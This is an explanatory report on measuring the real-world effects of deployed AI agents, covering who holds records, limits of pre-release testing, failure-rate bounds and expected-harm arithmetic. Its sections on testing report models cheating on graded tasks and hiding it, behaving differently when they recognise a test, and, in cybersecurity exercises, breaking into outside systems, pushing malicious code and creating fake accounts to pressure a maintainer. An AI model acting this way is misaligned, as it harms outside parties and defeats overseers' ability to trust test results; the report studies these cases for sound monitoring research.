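# Measuring the real-world effects of deployed AI agents

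## AI agents and who holds records of what they do

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its language model only produces text, and the software around the model turns some of that text into actions. Businesses and private users now use agents for tasks such as fixing code, sorting customer-service requests and booking restaurant tables. Measuring the real-world effects of this work requires knowing what agents did and what happened as a result, but no one holds a complete record of either. The evidence is split among the companies that run the models, the businesses that build agents on them, and the banks, websites and people the agents deal with.

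### Agents, tool calls and sessions

Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is. The definition above follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers can easily apply it to data, because a system either has tools or does not. But it is very broad, covering both a shop's chatbot that looks up one order number and a system that rewrites a program for an hour without supervision. The programmer Simon Willison's definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", is narrower. The textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, would include a thermostat. Anthropic regards its wording as compatible with both. Because definitions vary, two surveys that each report the share of firms using agents may be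 counting quite different things.

The smallest unit of agent activity usually recorded is the tool call, a single request by an agent to use a tool. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the developer's software sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, with the required format for each tool's inputs. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The developer's software then runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request, together with the conversation so far, and the model produces either another tool call or a final answer. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* describes the same process. Anthropic can run some tools, such as web search, on its own computers, but most tool use on its service goes through software that the customer wrote and runs. A session is the whole sequence of steps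 on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops.

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system or its effects after someone has put it to real use, whereas pre-deployment evaluation is testing in a controlled setting before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a narrower scope for monitoring. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but leaves out adoption and effects on society. That scope suits an engineer who wants to know whether a system still works, but it is too narrow for measuring agents' effects on the world because it excludes effects such as a supplier going unpaid.

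### One invoice, six parties

Suppose a furniture workshop rents an accounts agent from a software company. Its bookkeeper types an instruction to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice. The model responds with a call to the mail tool, and the agent's software fetches the invoice and returns its text. A second call looks up the purchase order, a third orders a bank transfer of €4,200 to the account number on the invoice, and a fourth emails the merchant about the payment. The model then writes a short summary for the bookkeeper, and the session ends. The session contains four tool calls and five requests to the model, one for the bookkeeper's instruction and one for each tool result.

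Suppose also that the invoice was forged and the account number belonged to a criminal. The money is gone, and the merchant still hasn't been paid. Six parties each hold part of the record of what happened.

| Party | In the example | What it can record | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that makes the model and, when it sells access directly, receives the requests | The text of the requests and responses, under the software company's account | Proof that the bank moved any money |
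| Cloud host | The company whose computers run the model, and which may sell access to it | The same text, if the software company bought the model through the host | The same proof, and any contact with the people affected |
| Deployer | The software company that built the agent and put it to work | The instruction, every tool call, the bank's reply and the order of the steps | What happened to the money after the bank replied |
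| User | The workshop and its bookkeeper | The instruction, the summary and the bank statement | The steps in between |
| Receiving service | The bank, and the mail service | A transfer with valid credentials: time, amount, both accounts | Any sign that an agent ordered it, or which agent |
| Affected third party | The timber merchant | An unpaid invoice and an email announcing payment | Nearly everything, including the fact that an agent was involved |

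One organisation may fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. If the workshop had built its own agent, it would be both deployer and user, and would hold both records. When different organisations fill the roles, knowledge of the risks is split between them, as the records are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users best understand what they will use a system for, and therefore how a failure would harm them, but may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the supply chain.

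### How long the records last

The model provider's records depend on how the deployer bought the model. If the software company buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic receives the requests and by default deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It keeps them for up to two years if its automatic classifiers flag a breach of its usage policy. OpenAI also keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but customers it has approved for "zero data retention" can have that content left out of the logs.

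The same software company could buy the same Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which the cloud host AWS sells access to models from many makers. Anthropic would then not see the exchange, because AWS runs the models in accounts that their makers cannot access. How much AWS keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS holds prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and that its staff may review them. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS holds nothing, whatever setting the customer picks. Anthropic has required the 30-day rule for its most capable models on every platform since June 2026, with exemptions for some customers. Who processes the data can also vary within one cloud company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two ways to buy Claude on Google Cloud, one in which Anthropic processes the data and one in which Google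 does.

So even if an agent behaves identically, its conversation may be stored by the provider, by the host or by neither. If the merchant gives customers a month to pay and sends a reminder a week after that, a provider that keeps records for 30 days will ordinarily have deleted the five requests before anyone has a reason to look for them.

The companies keep this content to catch misuse, and measurement is at most a by-product. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to try to get one past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives much the same reason but proposes a different remedy. Automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that only the customer has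 the keys to decrypt, and OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity without the content. This arrangement may suit a hospital or a bank, but it leaves outside researchers with very little to count except alerts.

The deployer's own activity log could outlast all of these, if it exists. AWS advises its customers to switch on a log of their model calls, including inputs and outputs, so the fullest record in the chain may depend on whether the deployer has turned on a setting. Rao and colleagues report that participants in workshops NIST held in 2025 said logging is hard when the parts of a system run on many separate machines, and that employers do not always know which AI services their staff use, especially on personal devices. An agent may also rely on tools that another company runs, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard for offering tools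 to agents. OpenAI warns its customers that whatever the agent sends to such a tool falls under the tool provider's retention rules.

### Three kinds of information

Keeping a log for longer would still document only one part of the chain. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information needed for monitoring into three kinds, based on what it describes and who usually has it.

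Information on model integration and use covers which businesses have built a model into their products, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily they use it. Hosts usually hold this information; in the example, the host would know how many requests come from makers of accounting software. Information on application use covers what people do with the finished product, including the purpose of a request, the tools involved and the logs of the exchange. Application developers usually hold this, and the software company would know how many invoices its agent had paid. Information on incidents and impacts covers failures, near misses and slow changes such as a fall in employment. Outside observation is usually a better source for this than company records. The merchant's complaint would fall into this category, as would a finding that workshops now employ fewer bookkeepers. *Safe beyond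 sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) had earlier made the same division using three questions: who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms it causes.

Stein and colleagues argue that the three sets of records must be linked before anyone can trace a harm to a use. In the forged invoice case, a thousand complaints about misdirected payments would establish that something was wrong, but not that agents had sent the money. The software company's figures would give the number of payments its agent made, but not which of them were misdirected. The host's figures would show how many accounting products use the same model, which matters only if that model is easy to fool with a forged invoice. To find the cause of a complaint, an investigator has to trace it to a payment, then to a session, and then to a model and the instructions it received. Even a complete trail for one case would not settle how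 much harm agents add, because the bookkeeper might have fallen for the same forgery.

A practical part of the argument is that information should lead to a specific correction. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which connects a drug's effects across the population with the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. They claim only that monitoring in other industries has been "at least partly effective", and note that transport accident boards have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. The comparison with drugs also makes AI monitoring look easier than it is, because a patient normally knows that she took a medicine and her doctor knows which one, while the timber merchant does not know that an agent was involved.

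The scheme has a gap for agents. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request data such as the degree of tool use, users' chat logs (anonymised, and with consent) and the number of accounts closed for misuse. None of these would show whether a model's instruction was carried out. Stein and Dunlop list hosts, application providers, users and affected people, but have no separate category for the service that receives the instruction. This omission matters little for a chatbot, because its output is the text itself. An agent's payment, however, is a separate event on another company's computers, and the bank holds the first independent evidence of it.

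The scheme also relies on hosts, and some agents have no host other than their deployer, which can run an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) on its own hardware. Stein and colleagues expect that information on integration and use would then be difficult to collect at scale, because there would be many small hosts.

### Where the records fail to join

Anthropic's study of agent use relied on records that show what agents ordered but not whether the orders were carried out. The company sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests to its models. Some of the calls ordered financial trades, and Anthropic states that it cannot determine whether those trades are executed. The model receives only what the customer's software reports, and software under test can report a successful trade that never happened. Anthropic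 believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations. It also cannot observe later stages of a customer's process, where a person may be checking the output of an agent that appears to work alone.

Anthropic also cannot reliably join separate API requests into sessions. In the invoice example this would be fairly easy, because the last request repeats the whole exchange. But a customer may have built separate agents to read, approve and pay invoices, each with its own conversation. The provider may then hold every request without being able to tell that they belong to one job. Anthropic therefore analysed its customers' agents one tool call at a time. It could follow the work of Claude Code, its own coding agent, from start to finish because it is both provider and deployer. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, so the findings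 may not apply to other work, such as bookkeeping.

The receiving service has the opposite problem, because it can observe the action but not the model calls behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a case from 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent and began to reconstruct the agent's actions. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible, and the connection emerged only when the two investigations met.

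Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can solve such cases one by one, using platform records, financial trails and legal process, and that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons. They worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. They base this on the growing backlog of reported software flaws and a forecast of how fast businesses will adopt agents, not on a count of agent incidents. The worry is plausible, but it would take such a count to show how pressing it is. Agent identifiers, which are labels attached to an agent's actions to show which agent acted, might shorten the investigations.

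Even with better labels, someone would still have to decide what to look for, and researchers would still need the right to see a bank's records or a software company's logs. What must be measured to know the effects of deployed agents, and who can measure it?

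## What tests before release can and cannot tell

Before renting its accounts agent to anyone, the software company in the invoice example could have forged some invoices, connected the agent to a dummy bank and counted how many forgeries the agent paid. This pre-deployment evaluation would have produced a failure rate without costing the timber merchant anything. But the company could learn only from real use how often forged invoices reach workshops and how often a bookkeeper notices in time to stop the transfer.

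### What the tester controls

| | Pre-deployment evaluation | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | The tester | Users, and anyone else whose text reaches the agent, including forgers |
| The right answer | Usually known, because the tester wrote the task | Often unknown until somebody complains |
| People who intervene | Usually none | Users who approve, correct and interrupt |
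| Consequences | None, as long as the test stays isolated | Real ones |
| Number of trials | Limited by the cost of building and running tasks | As many as people run, possibly millions |

Testers choose the tasks, so they can concentrate on rare and dangerous cases. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, an agent in real use would handle about 30 million invoices before it met 3,000 forgeries, and some of those forgeries would cost customers money. A tester can write 3,000 forgeries and run them all before release. The tester can also try the same forgery on two versions of the model, or change one line of the covering email and see whether the agent still pays. For abilities such as breaking into company networks, evidence from use would come only after someone had been harmed.

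Repeating a test matters because, as Rao and colleagues point out, a model may respond differently to the same input. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

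Even when a task has a known right answer, a model can produce that answer by exploiting a flaw in the task. A grader that checks only the answer will then credit the model with an ability it may not have. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that asking the models whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

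(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%. If customers then run the agent 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures.

The true failure rate may be zero, but the 3,000 clean tests can't rule out 10,000 failures in 10 million runs at the usual level of confidence. Ruling out more than ten would take 3 million clean tests. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or nearly 16,000 failures in 10 million runs. How much these numbers matter depends on the failure. Ten thousand badly worded emails would be a nuisance, but 10,000 payments of €4,200 to criminals would total €42 million.

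In practice, the usual problem is that the tests are not independent. A tester who writes 30 forged invoices and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 tests. But if the agent responds to the underlying trick and ignores the wording, those tests provide little more information than the original 30, and the bound on the failure rate is then 10%. The tests must also resemble the cases the agent will handle in use, because paying 3,000 genuine invoices correctly does not show whether the agent can detect a forged one.

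METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, faces the same difficulty when it measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length to measure performance at 99% reliability, which matches what 3/n gives for a failure rate of 1%. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, since a broken task looks like a failure by the model. METR's original test set had only about 170 tasks in total. Adding tasks would raise the cost of testing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers already struggling with the price of computing and the pace of new models.

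Monitoring covers far more runs than testing, but it loses some of this advantage because nobody checks every run. If reviewers would notice only a fraction d of the failures, then n runs without a reported failure give an upper bound of about 3/(dn) on the failure rate. A million sessions in which reviewers would catch one failure in ten therefore give about the same bound as 100,000 fully checked sessions. A tester who planted the forgeries knows how many there were, but the software company generally does not know d and would have to estimate it, for example by having people examine a random sample of payments.

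### Five hours of human work, 42 minutes of agent work

Even a well-built test of what an agent can do may be a poor guide to what people have it do. The best-known capability figure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a curve for each agent relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

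In February 2026 Anthropic compared this figure with data on the length of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's, so the difference between them does not show how much ability users leave unused. METR notes that agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. If an agent needs 20 minutes for a job that would take a programmer five hours, the job counts as five hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on Anthropic's. Elapsed time also depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer. Anthropic does not try to convert one measure into the other, but it suggests from the two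 together that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a turn may be short only because the agent worked quickly.

A common unit would not remove the gap. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas Claude Code pauses to ask questions and its users interrupt with corrections. A 50% chance of success is also far too low for much real work. Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR says that some tasks are not worth automating below 98%, and paying suppliers is presumably one of them. A follow-up study by METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, as an accounts agent might have to do on a bank's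 website.

Both figures are also dated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had warned in January that it had too few tasks longer than two hours to evaluate future models. Anthropic's figure of 42 minutes dates from the start of the year, so comparing it with a newer model's horizon would mean comparing different periods as well as different units.

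A fairer comparison would use human working time on both sides. The commentator Ramez Naam attempted this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google released on tasks their own staff give to AI. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the METR side from models' scores on a different capability index and because a company's staff choose which tasks to hand over. The direction of the gap is still believable, since METR itself says that its tasks, unlike much real work, are well defined and need little background knowledge.

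### When a model recognises the test

Tests of conduct also assume that the agent acts in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes this assumption less safe. AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

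In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, which it was. This does not mean that it changed its behaviour in those cases, or that it behaves badly when nobody is testing it. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the suspicion arose in 96% of real bookkeeping sessions, it would not distinguish tests from use, and the model's conduct in tests might carry over to use. If it arose in only 2% of them, AISI would have been observing the model in a condition that customers rarely encounter.

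In either case, good conduct in a test becomes harder to interpret. A model that declines to pay a forged invoice may be good at spotting forgeries, or it may have recognized that it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that cooperates during testing but collects passwords and resists shutdown after deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

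There is little evidence on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which this awareness shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, readers cannot correct the other test results for the effect of awareness.

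*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows what such an estimate could look like. In it, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, with the wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls the result tentative. But the design is sound because only the added line changed. Other testers could repeat it across many tasks.

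### Tests that reached real systems

Tests can themselves have real-world consequences, which the comparison so far has left out. Several did in 2026, including the OpenAI evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened the security of its tests.

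Anthropic's four cases arose from a misconfiguration that connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that the cases were hard to find. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a further set of tests that had also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only after it discovered that set in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Tests therefore need monitoring too, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though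 Anthropic held the transcripts.

Evaluation awareness may make a model behave better or worse. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that its behaviour was being measured. But a model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks because it expects nobody to get hurt. AISI's researchers rebuilt the July incident as a series of simulated tests to check possible explanations for it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A belief that the targets were simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

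Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do the same damage in a real deployment. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence. Newer models behaved better in AISI's investigation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

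Data from deployed agents may also include tests, since Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls contained what looked like evaluations. Anyone counting agent failures therefore has to record whether each run was a test and whether it could affect real systems.

### Using each to correct the other

Tests and monitoring supply different parts of the same estimate. For the accounts agent, losses per million invoices equal the number of forged invoices per million, multiplied by the share of forgeries that the agent pays and by the share of those payments that nobody stops in time. A test can measure the share of forgeries that the agent pays, but the other two factors can only come from records of the agent in use.

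Suppose 100 invoices in a million are forged, the agent pays 2% of forgeries in tests, and bookkeepers stop half of those payments. The software company should expect about one loss per million invoices. If complaints reveal ten, at least one of these estimates is wrong. Forgers may have found a trick that the tests left out, bookkeepers may have stopped reading the agent's summaries, or the agent may be more careful in tests than at work. Each possibility needs a different check. The first is the easiest to check, because the company can add the forged invoices that got through to its test set and try the current agent and any proposed fix on them.

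Rao and colleagues describe this kind of feedback, in which findings from use improve both the design of a system and the tests before its next release. AISI's reconstruction of its July incident applied the same idea to an event that began inside a test. Test results can also guide checks after release. If an agent in tests pays forged invoices mainly when the covering email sounds urgent, the company can first review real payments that came with urgent emails, and it will find more failures in the same number of hours.

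Failure counts from testing and deployment aren't comparable if the tester and the company define failure differently. A tester might record a failure as soon as the agent orders a mistaken transfer, while the company records one only when a customer loses money. A payment that a bookkeeper reversed within the hour would then be a failure under the tester's definition but not the company's.

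## The quantities that would have to be measured

Each condition that contributes to a loss has to be measured separately, because changing any one of them changes the total. A workshop loses €4,200 to a forged invoice only if the agent receives the invoice, mistakes it for a genuine bill, and has a tool that can pay it without anyone's approval. The bookkeeper must also notice too late, and the bank must be unable to recall the transfer. If the software company starts requiring approval for large payments and its customers' losses halve, the agent has not become better at spotting forgeries, but the total alone would not show that.

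| Link | Definition | Unit | Best available measure | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Agent activity in which the event could have occurred | Tool calls, sessions, payments or euros moved | Counts of requests, tool calls and completed payments | Model provider or host, deployer, receiving service |
| Available actions | What the agent's tools let it do | Number of tools, by type of action | The agent's tool list and permissions | Deployer; anyone, for published tools |
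| Autonomy | How far the agent works without human direction or approval | Share of actions that no person approved | Settings in the agent's code; approvals and interruptions in its log | Deployer |
| Stakes | What people stand to lose or gain from the action | Euros, records or people affected | The amount of a payment; otherwise a rating of the kind of work | Deployer, receiving service |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can restore the earlier state, and at what cost | A class on a scale, or the time and money needed | Labels assigned to tools in advance; records of attempted reversals | Deployer, receiving service |
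| Failure | An action that departs from what the user wanted or authorised | Failures per 1,000 actions | Tests with known answers; human review of randomly chosen sessions | Tester, deployer |
| Detection and correction | Noticing a failure and stopping or undoing it in time | Share of failures stopped, and time taken | A second review of a sample; cancelled and reversed actions | Deployer, user, receiving service |
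| Harm or benefit | A change in someone's situation that the agent caused | Euros, hours or injuries, for each group affected | Complaints, insurance claims and surveys, with a comparison group | Users, affected third parties, insurers, statistical offices |

The deployer could supply figures for every row except the last, because its records usually end before the harm or benefit appears.

### Autonomy, stakes and reversibility

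Three of these links have no natural unit, so researchers have had to construct scales for them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from the range of actions open to it. The agent's tools determine what it can do, and its configuration determines how much it does without a person. Two agents with the same payment tool differ in autonomy if only one waits for a person to approve each transfer.

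One way to measure an agent's configuration is to read its code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three raters score ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. The raters scored each application at one of three levels on five attributes, including which actions it can take and how often it consults its user. Their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools, which the framework does not list. Code inspection is cheap and safe, but while it can establish that a bookkeeper has to click "approve" before a payment is made, it can't show whether the bookkeeper reads the payments, and one who approves 200 in a row without reading them provides very little oversight. Cihon and colleagues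 also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. The answer may depend on what the agent does between requests.

Stein measures stakes with a survey from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The survey asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and money, and the answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. Stein gives each tool the score of the occupation it supports and counts anything above 75 as high-stakes. This method can sort many thousands of tools, but it rates the occupation rather than the action. For example, the medical tools in Stein's data process images and do not authorise prescriptions, yet they get the score of a medical occupation. When an action has a monetary value, as a payment does, the amount is a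 better measure.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for actions such as sending content to outsiders. It counts an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever undoes the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The workshop's bank transfer to the criminal meets the first condition, since the bank's log contains the old balance. It fails the other two because the workshop cannot take the money back by itself and the criminal has already received it.

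Assigning the classes is harder than defining them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools offered through MCP and put 21.5% of them in R4. One of the two then reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original label, and 67 were higher. Many of the differences were about who could reverse the action and whether outsiders might notice the change. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased work that someone else had added since. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file on one computer does not recall a version already released to the public.

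### Expected harm

The links combine into a single estimate. For each type of action a, let N be the number of times agents take it, p the probability that it fails, u the probability that nobody catches the failure in time, and s the average severity of an uncaught failure. Then

expected harm = Σₐ Nₐ × pₐ × uₐ × sₐ

where Σ means adding up the results for all types of action. Suppose that in one month the accounts agent files a million invoices in folders and pays the same million. All the figures below are invented.

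| | Filing an invoice | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability of failure (p) | 1 in 100 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability that nobody catches it in time (u) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Severity (s) | €1 | €4,200 |
| Expected harm | €1,000 | €4,200 |

There are 10,000 failures in filing invoices and two in paying them, and the bookkeepers stop one of the two payment failures. The payment that gets through does more than four times as much damage as all the misfiled invoices together. A company that ranked its problems by number of failures would therefore work on filing first, even though it does less damage.

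The other factors matter just as much. If bookkeepers stopped reading the agent's summaries and caught no bad transfers, the expected harm from payments would double to €8,400, even though the agent had not changed. If instead the bank could recall any transfer, however late, for a €20 fee, this expected harm would fall to €20, less than the expected harm from filing.

The calculation has to treat each type of action separately. Averaging the two columns gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, a 30% chance that a failure goes uncaught and a severity of about €2,100. Multiplying these averages by two million actions gives €6.3 million, but the true total is €5,200. The averages pair the high failure rate of filing with the high cost of a lost payment, a combination that never occurs. The same error can arise within one type of action, so if large payments get more checks than small ones, the company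 should separate them too.

Rare failures also bring the most uncertainty. If the software company's only evidence were its 3,000 tests without a failure, it could not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the expected harm from payments would be €2.1 million, 500 times the figure in the table. By contrast, a few thousand real filings would be enough to estimate the misfiling rate fairly well.

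Severity is hard to estimate from past cases, because the worst cases may still be to come. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by a company that insures AI, that the most severe cases have been getting worse, from a refund policy that a chatbot made up in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of published cases, lacks adequate information on financial loss and on whether the harm could be reversed. Some harms, such as a leaked medical record, have no agreed price, and it may be more honest to count them separately than to convert them into euros.

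### Rates and denominators

A failure rate divides failures by exposure, which can usually be measured in more than one way. Suppose a new version of the accounts agent makes eight tool calls per invoice where the old one made four, and still loses one payment per million invoices. Its losses per tool call have halved, but its customers are no safer. Losses per invoice are more useful to a workshop deciding whether to rent the agent, and losses per euro moved may suit an insurer. To find out whether the agent has improved, the company needs to measure the share of forged invoices that the agent pays.

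Answering any of these questions requires a denominator as well as a count. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that AI is spreading faster than people's ability to make it safe. That may be true, but the figures cannot establish it because they don't account for how much AI was used. If the use of AI grew more than the 2.4-fold rise in incidents over those two years, and the same share of incidents became public, incidents per use fell.

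Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Reports could double because agents are used twice as much, because they fail twice as often, or because journalists have become twice as interested. Reports could also double while agents become more reliable, if use grew fourfold and the failure rate halved. To separate these possibilities, Mengesha and colleagues start from a fixed form of question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For the accounts agent, the question might be how many of the invoices that agents process for small firms lead to a payment to the wrong account each year.

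Mengesha and colleagues give a worked example about chatbots rather than agents. It covers conversations in which people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Reports of such harmful conversations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which people sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, although the sixfold rise in database entries alone would suggest that chatbots were getting much worse.

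The fall in the rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues had no independent count of harmful conversations. They multiplied their estimate of exposure by a share of undesired responses derived from OpenAI's published results, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. Dividing the result by exposure just returns that share. The share may also be too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI's results came from especially challenging ones. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure rose while the harm rate fell at 58.6%. The example is more useful for showing how far counts and rates can diverge than as a finding about chatbots.

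Self-driving cars have a much better denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's official records of miles driven autonomously and corrects for the delay between an event and its report. Without that correction, the latest months would always look safer than they were. For deepfakes, the same study has to estimate exposure from how many people have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Bookmarks reflect interest more than use. Even with good mileage data, proving a difference in safety between driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles because severe crashes are rare, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

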